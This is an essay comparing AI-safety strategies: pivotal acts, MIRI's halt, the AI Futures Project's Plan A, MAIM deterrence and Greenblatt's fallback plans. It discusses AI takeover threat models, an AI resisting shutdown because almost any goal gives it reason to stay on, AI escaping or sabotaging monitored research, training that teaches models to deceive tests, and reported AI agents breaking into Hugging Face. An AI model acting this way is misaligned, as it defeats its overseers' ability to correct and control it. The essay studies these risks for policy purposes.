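In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do so too. A developer that made its own system safe and then stopped would only postpone the disaster. He compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but doesn't prevent a rival from destroying the world six months later. The pivotal act therefore has to take away everyone else's ability to build an unaligned superintelligence. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it because it would take slightly more power than a real pivotal act.

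He would consider an AI aligned enough if it carried out such a task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. It would not have to want everything people want. An AI that did, which he calls a sovereign, could safely run the future with nobody able to correct it, but he thinks human values are too complicated to instil at the first attempt. The alternative is a corrigible AI, which has other goals but lets people correct it or switch it off. He considers this less hopeless but still unworkable, because an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would accept a shutdown without seeking one.

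MIRI (2017) made the idea central to a fundraising appeal, reasoning backwards from a good future. It argued that people would need a stable period to decide what they wanted, so they would first have to end the danger from AGI. That would take new technology, most likely developed by an AGI limited to a few scientific and engineering tasks, which MIRI called "minimal aligned AGI". A project could build one only if it had a lead over its rivals, tight secrecy, trustworthy leaders, and a detailed understanding of what each part of its system was doing. MIRI believed no existing project met all these conditions.

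### Strong enough and still safe

Let N be the capability that a pivotal act needs, and D the capability at which an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone. A developer could rely on the AI's weakness to keep people safe only if

N < D

Yudkowsky argues that no AI could be powerful enough to stop all others yet too weak to threaten its makers. If stopping the others took only human ability, people could do it now without AI. They can't, because other people of roughly equal ability would oppose them. The AI would have to find a way to succeed that its makers couldn't find, and a system that can defeat every other government and company for its makers could probably defeat its makers too.

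Yudkowsky argues against relying on the makers to check the AI's plan before it acts, because if they could foresee every effect of the plan, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field. This is too strong as a general rule, since mathematicians can check proofs they could never have found. But Arbital considers a sealed-off AI that outputs only proofs a computer can verify, and finds no obvious way to save the world with it. No computer can verify that a plan to stop every other developer would work, because that depends on how people, machines and governments would react.

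Limiting the AI's abilities would help somewhat. If each ability has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, a system with ten abilities has a 60% chance of working as intended, and a system with thirty has a 21% chance. But abilities are hard to separate. As Yudkowsky puts it, nobody can build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

Keeping an AI weak is also a poor substitute for aligning it. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, MIRI's Rob Bensinger says that a good design should fail safely even if the AI is much smarter than its makers intended. The discussion below it adds that an AI should not search for solutions its makers don't want, even if it lacks the hardware to find them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face searched for and found a solution their makers didn't want.

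None of this proves that N always exceeds D. Nobody can measure either one, and part of Yudkowsky's evidence is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act without finding one. His argument is most convincing when one developer has to overcome everybody else's resistance.

### The harm done by planning

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks the plan would do damage long before anyone carried it out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he considers a company that plans to shut down all its rivals by force. Its staff would have to accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, so other organisations would not want to work with it. As the company grew, employees would come to distrust colleagues who expressed ordinary doubts. If it built a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to act before its rivals could defend themselves, and might do something rash. Rivals would hear of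 the plan from departing staff, fear for their safety, and race harder. The secrecy on MIRI's list would make this worse, because outsiders couldn't check what the project intended.

*Claim: Credible plans for a “pivotal act” may drive AI race dynamics* models the last of these dangers as a game between two equally capable developers. Racing causes a catastrophe with probability p, which is worth −1 to both, and not racing is worth 0. If the race ends well, the winner gets u₁, the loser gets a smaller amount u₂, and the winner controls all further AI development. Starting a race is worthwhile when

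(1 − p) × u₁ > p

If each developer is equally likely to win, and a second racer adds no risk, joining a race that the other has started is worth an extra

(1 − p) × (u₁ − u₂) ÷ 2

Suppose p is 20%. If the winner would share the benefits, u₁ might be 0.2 and u₂ 0.1. Nobody would want to start, and joining would be worth only 0.04. If the winner would shut the loser down, u₁ might be 0.5 and u₂ −0.5. Starting would be worthwhile, and joining would be worth 0.4, ten times as much. These values are only illustrations, and companies have raced hard without announcing any such plan, so the additional harm might be small. But it is hard to dispute that a plan to shut the loser down makes racing more attractive.

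Critch agrees that if the first AGI were safe, an unsafe one elsewhere could still cause extinction. He denies that the first careful developer must therefore stop the others itself. Before reaching AGI, that developer would have surprising capabilities it could show to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. He also thinks humanity should have ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but wants someone other than AI developers to control them.

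One commenter objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, because people who favour pivotal acts usually doubt that anyone can persuade the world's institutions to act. The 2026 break-ins are some evidence for both sides, since they led politicians to propose bans and international safeguards, but no major government has agreed to stop.

In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that many states and companies could make the same large change in small steps. His example is a more secure internet with a network of devices to disable any hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that this was also frightening, only vaguer. He asked who would control the network and what would happen to countries that refused to let it monitor their computers. He said he had chosen destroying GPUs as his own example to be frank about how frightening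 such plans are. His criticism of Critch's example is fair, but governments that had negotiated such a system together would have less reason to fear it than one imposed on them by a single company.

Small changes can also add up. A participant in the discussion of Critch's second essay complained that the idea of a pivotal act excludes efforts such as getting 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If there were twenty careless developers and a fifth of those remaining reformed each year, about two would be left after ten years. Yudkowsky thinks two would be enough to destroy the world, but Barak might consider them survivable as long as aligned systems had nearly all the computing power.

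### Conquest or enforcement

Leahy, who wants a global ban before anyone starts a safe project, objects more bluntly. He says anyone who tries to build superintelligence unilaterally is openly threatening the world with violent conquest, and that "pivotal action" is a code word for this. Good intentions would not remove the threat, because other governments could not be sure of them. Even if those governments believed the project's promises, it would still be forcing its idea of a good world on them. A nuclear power that expected a foreign company to disable its computers might well attack first.

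Some defenders answer that the world should handle the problem together, but since it isn't doing so, whoever first builds a powerful enough AI must act alone. This explains why a developer might feel obliged to act, but not why anyone else should tolerate the developer doing so.

A better reply is that a pivotal act need not be unilateral. A halt that lasted until researchers solved alignment would itself be pivotal. The main doubt is whether inspectors could maintain it that long. Governments could use AI systems built for particular tasks to find hidden chips and protect monitoring equipment from hackers. Researchers could also practise alignment on these systems, making each new one slightly more capable as their methods improved.

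This version changes the comparison between N and D. A commenter on Critch's first essay pointed out that unlimited technical ability or unlimited political support would be enough alone, but a realistic plan needs some of both. If the United States and China already wanted to stop, the AI would have far less resistance to overcome, so a system weak enough to be safe might succeed.

The two governments would still have to trust each other with the system. An AI that could find every hidden chip might also find military secrets, and if either government used it without warning, the agreement could collapse. If the system exceeded the governments' own training limits, they would also have to exempt it. A pivotal act of this kind could strengthen a halt but not replace it, because the governments have to reach a political agreement first.

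### How MIRI changed its strategy

MIRI's original aim was nearly the opposite of its present one. According to its *Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), its founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would mean greater morality. Yudkowsky then concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003. It still thought it might have to build a safe AI itself, and its 2013 bylaws allowed for this "as necessary".

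By 2017 MIRI expected someone else to build the minimal AGI. Bensinger explained that the steps in the fundraising appeal described the most plausible path to success, not MIRI's own plan. MIRI's role was to help developers choose designs that people could understand and align. In 2017 it also began looking for a new technical basis for AI that did not depend on the usual training methods. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed".

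In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that the world needed a pivotal act but that nobody knew how to align an AI that could perform one, which left MIRI without a workable plan. He also wrote that if the leading developers all held back, they would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. Scher and colleagues later proposed a plan to limit chips and research, which comes close to attempting such a stop.

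MIRI changed its priorities in 2023. GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, and their hope of a technical solution in time fell further. But policymakers and the public also took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the US Senate's majority leader opened a forum on AI by asking attendees how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI still considered policy work very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated the new objective of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI's new hope resembled Critch's 2022 claim that visible advances in AI could win over outsiders.

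Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed and thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. A commenter on the update also disagreed, estimating that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them from similar starting assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was unsolvable. The small number of attempts is a good reason to fund new approaches, but it doesn't weaken the case for a halt, which would give those approaches more time.

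Yudkowsky and Soares now reject the idea that a trustworthy group should build powerful AI first. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a supplement to their book, they say that an AI does not get its preferences from whoever is closest to it. But they still recommend making people more intelligent so that they can solve alignment, which is one of the pivotal acts on Arbital's list.

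Some people still defend pivotal acts that use AI, especially those who want governments to control the system. In the discussion of Critch's second essay, one participant said most of humanity's hope lay in somebody performing a pivotal act, while another put the chance that a planned one would be the solution at 2–5%. The first participant also objected to making the subject taboo, because people would then have to improvise a pivotal act at the last minute if one proved necessary. This is a good argument for discussing such plans in public, where other governments and companies can object to them, but not for letting a company prepare one in secret.

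## Halting now or continuing under tight control

If the United States and China could stop everyone else from building superintelligence, they could use the same inspectors and control over chips to keep building AI slowly themselves. Stronger AI might then do most of the alignment research. MIRI would use that power to halt AI development, while the AI Futures Project, which also fears an AI takeover, would use it for controlled development.

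The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a year-by-year scenario that its authors recommend and call Plan A. They expect that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and they would delay it to 2040. They call a full shutdown Plan S. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists the authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, had already outlined the idea in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), where Plan A meant strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work.

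### How Plan A would work

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, gives a shorter account in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In it, the two governments find about 98.5% of the world's AI chips and move them to data centres open to each other's auditors. From the early 2030s they let companies train stronger models, under a ceiling on capability that rises at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and put billions of copies to work on alignment. Around 2040, if they are very sure they have aligned AI, they give it the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to set policy.

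The expert-level AI would not need to be fully trustworthy, because it would work in guarded data centres under constant monitoring. Alexander accepts that these safeguards would not contain a superintelligence. The plan resembles Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause, but two governments would control the pace.

| | Scher and colleagues' halt | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | At most 10^24 FLOP | A shared ceiling on capability, raised in steps |
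| Chips | Limited production | Many more, in inspected data centres |
| Research on better methods | Banned | Slowed by regulation, with the results made public |
| Who does the alignment research | People, with today's AI | Mostly expert-level AI |
| Length | No end date, possibly decades | About ten years |

Both sides expect people to build superintelligence eventually, and they disagree mainly about what to do in the first ten years. Scher and colleagues want to prevent it only until someone can build it safely. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors said that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to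 Plan A* (2026).

### Whether a safe AI can do the hard research

Plan A needs AI that is strong enough to solve problems people can't solve in time, but too weak to escape or sabotage the work. Yudkowsky's objection to pivotal acts is that an AI capable of one could also defeat its makers. This objection is weaker against Plan A, because the AI has to do research for two cooperating governments rather than overpower anyone.

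Soares wrote, "Humans working with AIs on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers." He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he doubts people would listen to it. MIRI has held a version of this view for years. When OpenAI published its approach to alignment, Rob Bensinger reported that Yudkowsky and Soares were glad it had a plan but disagreed with using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI".

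*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, argues for continuing under tight control rather than halting now. People might need hundreds or thousands of years to solve alignment well enough to avoid the worst outcomes, and many fast AI researchers might do it much sooner. They would also be studying the kind of AI that matters, whereas someone who had paused to study safety before the transformer was invented might have had to discard most of the results.

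AI already shows some judgement in ordinary AI research. In Anthropic's tests on real projects, Claude's choice of next step was at least as good as the human researcher's 64% of the time by April 2026. But in such work, researchers can often test an idea by running an experiment.

AI agents can do some alignment research by trial and error if researchers can measure the failure they want to fix, such as how often a small model deceives its users. But nobody can measure whether a superintelligence would turn on its makers once it could. A method that makes a small model less deceptive on a test might also train a more capable one to deceive in ways the test misses.

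Without a score, somebody has to judge which ideas are sound. Alexander expects a key part of the early work to be making the AI trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research. People would then have to judge whether the AI had become that trustworthy.

Using many AI judges would help only if they made different mistakes. If 101 judges were each right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. Copies of one model tend to share their errors, and when they do, the vote is little more accurate than a single judge.

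One supporter of a halt argues that AIs aren't good at the work that limits progress in alignment research, and aren't likely to become good at it soon. That could be wrong, since the models Plan A would rely on don't exist yet. Until AI proves to be a good judge of safety research, people would have to judge it themselves, at human speed.

It may also be impossible to hold AI at expert level for years. A reader of Mowshowitz's review objected that millions of AIs as good as top experts would produce superintelligence long before 2040, probably within a few years. Plan A's shared ceiling is meant to prevent this, but governments would have to enforce it against the best AI researchers in history.

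### How much research ten years would contain

Suppose Plan A spends five years reaching expert-level AI and five years using it. Suppose also that the AI does a share s of alignment research almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. Measured in years of ordinary human research, the decade then contains

5 + 5 ÷ (1 − s)

If the AI can do half of the work, the decade yields 15 years of research. If it can do 80%, the decade yields 30 years, as much as a thirty-year halt in which people work without stronger AI. At 99%, it yields 505 years. To get a thousand years of research out of the decade, people could do no more than about 0.5% of the work themselves. The largest gains promised for Plan A therefore depend on delegating nearly everything, including judgements that no test can score. More modest gains are possible without delegating that much, and thirty years of research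 in ten would still be attractive if the agreement was unlikely to last for thirty.

Governments could also use the decade to choose safer but less efficient methods. For example, they could ban designs that make an AI's reasoning unreadable, even if reaching the same capability then took more chips. No company could do this in a race without falling behind. Governments that chose a halt could also take this approach once development resumed.

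*Five counterintuitive insights* gives a co-author's estimates of the chance of a great future: 95% if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown that harshly limits computing power and makes no exceptions for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. The 50% figure does not apply to the halt MIRI wants, which could last much longer and would exempt some safety work. The 95% figure assumes that things go to plan, but the same co-author accepts an estimate that such an agreement has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If a breakdown left the world no better off than no slowdown, the overall chance of a great future would fall to under 60%.

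### Whether an agreement would last thirty years

Plan A argues against a halt mainly because the agreement might break down. One of its authors reports that this often happened in the wargames they ran of such agreements. Players can't reproduce the fear or the domestic politics of a real crisis, so the wargames are better evidence about how an agreement might fail than about how often. Lifland estimates the risk of a breakdown at 35–40% in the first five years, counting agreements that survive in name but stop working.

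If the 50% risk over ten years repeated every decade, an agreement would have a 12.5% chance of lasting thirty years. If the risk fell after the first five years and then stayed at the level the estimates imply for years six to ten, the chance would be about 20%. Both figures are well below the 55% that a steady yearly risk of 2% would give.

Alexander cites arms control as evidence. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, while the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023. The START example supports MIRI's position about as much as his, because the two rivals limited their most important weapons for roughly as long as MIRI wants, although both kept large arsenals throughout.

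The two plans need different lengths of time, so a fair comparison multiplies the chance of lasting by the chance of success. Let a be the chance that Plan A succeeds if its agreement lasts ten years, and b the chance that a halt succeeds if it lasts thirty. Counting every breakdown as a failure, with a 50% chance of lasting ten years and a 20% chance of lasting thirty, Plan A is better when

0.5 × a > 0.2 × b, or a > 0.4 × b

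Someone who gives both plans good odds should choose Plan A. Someone who shares Soares's doubts might put a at 10% and b at 50%, and should choose the halt even though it would probably collapse. If the yearly risk is a steady 2%, the threshold rises to about 0.67 × b. So the disagreement about how long agreements last matters less than the one about whether AI can do the research, unless someone is fairly close to the threshold.

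The calculation leaves out the effects of a breakdown. If a halt failed in its third year, the world would have roughly today's AI and three more years of human research. If Plan A failed then, the world would have better alignment research but also stronger AI, and possibly many more chips to race with. To guard against this, Plan A proposes that the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia and that China build its own in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy those chips before the neighbouring power could seize them, and both would fall back on a smaller reserve. One critic Mowshowitz quotes couldn't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres.

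Secret projects threaten both plans, though a halt would leave them much less to copy. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the risk that one overtakes Plan A at about 20%. It estimates that about 38% of all progress under Plan A would leak to such projects, compared with 7% under strict secrecy, because the plan would publish training code and methods so that outsiders could check them.

In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a critic suggested making a halt more durable by destroying many chips, the factories that make them, and the machines those factories need. The critic thought that if the agreement then failed, rebuilding everything and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate a new agreement. One of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner a greater advantage if few other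 chips existed. Scher and colleagues rejected this option, but it is worth reconsidering if an agreement is as likely to break down as these estimates suggest.

### How bad a Chinese-led superintelligence would be

Some people would accept a higher risk of misalignment to keep China from leading. If a superintelligence that obeyed the Chinese government would be nearly as bad as extinction, slowing down for the sake of alignment gains much less. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who considers China's present oppression of millions a greater danger than runaway AI. Mowshowitz himself would happily give up half of the reachable universe for a deal.

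That belief is mostly a reason to race instead of adopting either plan. One of Plan A's defenders thinks a Chinese-led superintelligence would be worse than a democratic one, but is still willing to make concessions to improve the odds of alignment. A supporter of a halt could take the same position.

Under a halt, the United States and China obey the same limit on training, and neither gains much from new AI. Under Plan A, they have to keep dividing economic gains that grow very fast. In Alexander's example, if America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. The scenario deals with this by confining AI-driven growth to special zones that both sides monitor. Some of Mowshowitz's correspondents think that China would accept equality but never an agreement that kept it behind, and that the United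 States would insist on staying ahead. He concedes that there may be no terms that both would accept. The two countries would still be rivals under a halt, but they would have less to bargain over each year.

### Which plan has a way out

Plan A's supporters complain that MIRI's agreement doesn't explain how it would end. Their own plan moves from expert-level AI to a much better science of alignment, and then to superintelligence. Alexander hopes the AI researchers will replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind that people can prove safe. If the researchers say they need until 2100, he would wait.

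MIRI's main proposal for the halt is to make human researchers more intelligent. Kokotajlo's team doubts that this would help as much as MIRI hopes, partly because many very intelligent people already work at the companies racing to build superintelligence. The council in Scher and colleagues' agreement could also approve new training if it saw convincing evidence of safety. One defender of a halt argued that nobody can usefully specify now what that evidence would be, and that better-informed people should decide later.

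Plan A's sequence is clearer, but each step depends on the one before it. If expert-level AI makes little progress on the hard problems, governments would have stronger AI but no solution, and would have to halt after all. Soares thinks Plan A might work this way, by producing evidence that persuades leaders to stop. People who oppose superintelligence on any terms object to the planned ending itself. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a commenter called handing control to AI in barely more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent".

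### Which is easier to adopt and to run

Axios' *First look* (2026) presents Plan A as a middle course, in which people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. Its economic promises would make it easier to win support for than an open-ended halt. In the scenario, every American receives $25,000 of AI-created wealth in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. These figures depend on far faster growth than any economy has achieved, but even a tenth of these amounts would be much more than a halt could offer voters.

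A halt is easier to put in a slogan, and the bills and petitions of 2026 ask for a ban or a pause, not ten years of managed growth. One commenter argued that political momentum now favours a shutdown. Plan A would also start with a temporary stop, so investors would panic under either plan. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion guessed that the initial crash under Plan A would be 30–50% as large as the crash if governments announced they were dismantling the chip industry.

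Plan A would be much harder to run than to announce. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the scenario explains in detail how governments would watch every data centre but hardly explains how they would decide what to permit there. In another critic's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its model more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter. The American regulator has only 200 staff, many of them busy with complaints about biased chatbots and a data centre's environmental harm. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies elsewhere have copied the method. The critic doubted that governments could slow research by more than half in this way.

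Under a halt, inspectors would still have to decide which research to forbid, and Scher and colleagues haven't settled that either. But they would not also have to decide every few months how much more capable AI may safely become. Greenblatt says that even a badly run version of Plan A would help, because verification and openness achieve a lot on their own. This is plausible early on, while models are close to today's, but less so near the ceiling, where one wrong approval could produce an AI that nobody can contain.

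The money that would help win support for Plan A would also make the plan harder to abandon. Soares hopes that leaders will see the warning signs and halt, but they would have to do so during the greatest economic boom in history, after voters had begun to live on the proceeds.

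## What pessimists can do without an international halt

Plan A proposes ten years of controlled development. Its team puts the chance that governments will adopt it or something like it at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. MIRI considers its own campaign for a halt very unlikely to succeed. Pessimists therefore also need plans for a world with neither a halt nor anything like Plan A.

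Work on these fallbacks could reduce risk as much as campaigning for an agreement. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 55% without an agreement and that an agreement has a 10% chance. Doubling that chance would lower the overall risk by 4 percentage points (10% of the 40-point difference). Cutting the risk without an agreement from 55% to 50% would lower it by 4.5 points (90% of 5 points).

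### A country that stops or slows down alone

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months. The American lead over China does not seem to have grown since. In July 2026, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a president who wanted to stay ahead of China could slow American AI by no more than a few months.

But drawing level with the Americans is easier than going beyond them. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese developers get many of their core ideas from American companies, through public products, leaks, distillation and probably spying. He concludes that the best way to slow Chinese AI may be to slow American AI. Let g be the time Chinese developers need to catch up, Y the number of years from today's frontier to superintelligence at the present pace, and c the share of their progress that depends on copying. Once they have nothing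 left to copy, they advance at only 1 − c times their old speed, so an American halt delays superintelligence by

g + Y × c ÷ (1 − c)

With a six-month gap and superintelligence three years away, the delay is six months if c is zero, 15 months if it is 20%, and three and a half years if it is 50%. Nobody has measured c. It would probably fall during a halt, as American researchers took jobs abroad and China invested more in original work. American voters might also abandon the halt once China was ahead.

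Kokotajlo suggested a milder step, which he described as off the top of his head. American AI companies now use perhaps half of their computing power for research and training. A law could limit this to 20% and leave the rest for customers, and officials could check the split without much expertise. He guessed that American progress would slow by 25–50%. If China kept up its old pace, a six-month American lead would last two years with a 25% slowdown and one year with a 50% slowdown. China would then move ahead, so in both cases superintelligence would arrive only six months later than without the law. The delay would be longer only if Chinese progress slowed too.

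Leahy and Alfour think any country should ban superintelligence without waiting for others, because a system nobody can control threatens the country that builds it. They think a country should restrict chips and existing AI only alongside others, since its army, scientists and businesses depend on both. They oppose a ban on new American data centres partly because companies could build abroad or get more from the data centres they have. They cite an estimate that training a model as good as GPT-2 now costs about $73, while training GPT-2 itself may have cost $43,000.

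### Coalitions that leave some countries out

A halt by the United States and China would have to be enforced elsewhere to last more than a couple of years. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by both countries could persuade nearly everyone else to join, or suppress the projects of those who refused.

A coalition without China would be much weaker. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could still withhold advanced chips and the machines that make them, which would slow Chinese developers as long as smugglers and Chinese factories couldn't fill the gap. But if the members kept building stronger AI themselves, China would reasonably see the restrictions as a blockade by a competitor and have no reason to join later.

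Leahy and Alfour propose treaties that take effect only when enough countries have signed, so that no country has to commit first and hope others follow. The threshold matters a great deal, because a treaty that needed fifty signatures might take effect with fifty countries that own hardly any AI chips. A treaty whose members had to hold 90% of the world's AI chips could not take effect without the United States, and probably not without China. Such a treaty would gain no time until it took effect, but governments could settle its wording and train its inspectors while they waited.

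### Banning only AI that improves AI

Representative Casar's idea for a bill against recursive self-improvement targets the step that many pessimists fear most. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how that step might happen. In its example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The paper argues that people would probably lose control of such a process if they ran it at full speed. A ban that worked would prevent this acceleration, so the same development would still take a decade.

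Writing such a ban is difficult because AI already does a growing share of AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve their term, "intelligence recursion", for research with no human involvement. A law with the same definition would be easy to avoid. If people still do a share h of the work at their old pace, research can speed up by a factor of at most

1 ÷ h

If a law required only some human involvement in research, a company could comply by keeping people in charge of 2% of the work and still go up to fifty times faster. Limiting the pace of progress, or the computing power companies use for research, would be more effective.

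Kokotajlo would like a law that lets the American government see what AI companies are doing and stop a runaway acceleration. He suggests that the Supreme Court or a congressional committee oversee how the president uses this power. But if only the United States had such a law, it would prevent a runaway acceleration only until the first foreign developer learned to automate its research. If automation made that developer ten times faster, it could close a six-month gap in about three weeks.

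### Getting ready to stop quickly

An agreement that is impossible today might become possible after a disaster. Suppose each year brings a 10% chance of an event that makes the American and Chinese governments willing to halt, and that superintelligence is four years away. If they then needed two years to bring a halt into effect, the event would have to come within the first two years, which has a 19% chance. If advance preparation cut that delay to six months, the chance of halting in time would rise to 31%.

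Lawyers could draft the treaty and the domestic laws in advance, and engineers could develop the equipment. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that companies should already be building devices to verify what chips are doing, and kits that restrict a data centre to running finished models. The initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

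Finding chips takes longer. Smuggled chips are usually discussed as a problem for American export controls, but Kokotajlo points out that they are also a problem for the Chinese government, which can't show inspectors chips it has lost track of. He would therefore either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them.

Preparation takes few resources and is useful under almost any plan, but its success depends on a disaster that is bad enough to change minds and small enough to survive. Even then, leaders might fix only the immediate problem, as Britain did when it responded to hackers by improving its cyber defences.

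### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Governments that don't trust each other enough to sign a treaty might still deter each other. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any country that tries to use AI to dominate the world should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They would do so because the country could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and impose its will on everyone else.

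The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would first read a developer's messages. Insiders or hackers would then secretly corrupt training data or degrade a training run. If that failed, a rival could openly disable a data centre's cooling or power, and then bomb the site or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues believe a government could not easily protect itself. Burying a large data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

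Hendrycks and colleagues regard MAIM as more realistic than a voluntary moratorium. Moratorium proposals often call for everyone to stop once AI can hack or act on its own, but armies want AI with these abilities. They also fear that officials in a race would accept a risk of disaster above 10%. Before the first nuclear test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

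The threat of sabotage could fail because a rival doesn't notice the project in time or because the attack doesn't work. If a rival has an 80% chance of noticing and its attack has an 80% chance of succeeding, a forbidden project still has a 36% chance of surviving. Secret attacks also delay projects without doing much to deter them, because training can go wrong for many ordinary reasons, and a company that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will fix the bug and try again. Hendrycks and colleagues count these ordinary failures as an advantage because they give hackers cover.

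*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that covert sabotage may stop working as AI improves surveillance and projects become resistant to cyberattack. Rivals would then have only missiles left, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. This objection is hard to avoid, because developers need the same defences to keep thieves from stealing their models. If governments kept data centres open to sabotage by rivals, the models would also be easier to steal.

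Verification is another weak point. A government deciding whether to attack has to distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI, which may use the same buildings and much of the same code. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections for this purpose, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. They also want clear warnings about what would provoke each kind of attack, data centres far from cities, and switches that let several countries shut a project down together. With all this in place, MAIM would look a lot like a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope countries would use it to negotiate.

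Plan A contains a more orderly form of the same threat. New American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and new Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. Either government could then disable the other's new data centres without a missile strike, but both would first have to agree to build this mechanism into their chips.

### Plans for falling political will

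Ryan Greenblatt's ladder of plans, which *AI 2040* also uses, describes what developers and the American government could do with less and less cooperation.

| Plan | What happens | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down and verify it | About ten years |
| B | The United States slows down and tries to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage | Longer than its natural lead, if the sabotage works |
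| C | The leading developer spends its lead on safety | 1–12 months |
| D | Companies race through the automation of AI research | Little |

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have drafted detailed advice for Plan C, which *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. They assume a responsible company is ahead and its leaders would accept a delay of several months despite the sacrifice. Under their plan, the company keeps improving its AI until the system could, with some further work, take over AI research and safety research. It then stops making the AI generally more capable and uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy. Afterwards it hands the project over to the AI, with enough of the lead left for the AI to stay ahead of careless competitors.

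The company waits this long because a more capable AI can do more of the safety work. If the AI did 80% of that work almost instantly, a six-month pause would produce as much research as humans ordinarily do in two and a half years. That is useful, but far too little for someone who thinks the problem needs decades. Greenblatt and Larsen write that a misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, and they expect real companies to act much less reasonably than the plan advises.

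They recommend a different schedule if Chinese progress comes mostly from stolen American models and methods. A fast American company would then mainly be speeding up its rival, so it would give up almost nothing by slowing down early. In the opposite case, better security would help a company by making its lead last longer.

Plan B might gain more time than Plan C, but its methods, such as sabotage, would make China less willing to negotiate. In the AI Futures Project's short fictional scenarios for Plans B, C and D, the United States and China first try to reach an agreement but fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. This suggests that accepting inspectors would be a better first step than sabotage.

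Under Plan D, nobody with power is trying to slow down. Kokotajlo thinks a loss of control is more likely than not if the current race continues.

### Companies that stop, or promise to

Greenblatt and Larsen also consider a company that stops and lets its competitors overtake it, which they call "self immolation". The company could put all its resources into safety and give the results to whoever ends up in front. Stopping would also show governments that its warnings were sincere. But competitors might not use the research, although *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* notes that companies have a selfish reason to believe they wouldn't. Greenblatt and Larsen think it quite plausible that people will look back on stopping as the obviously moral choice, but they doubt that any chief executive would choose it.

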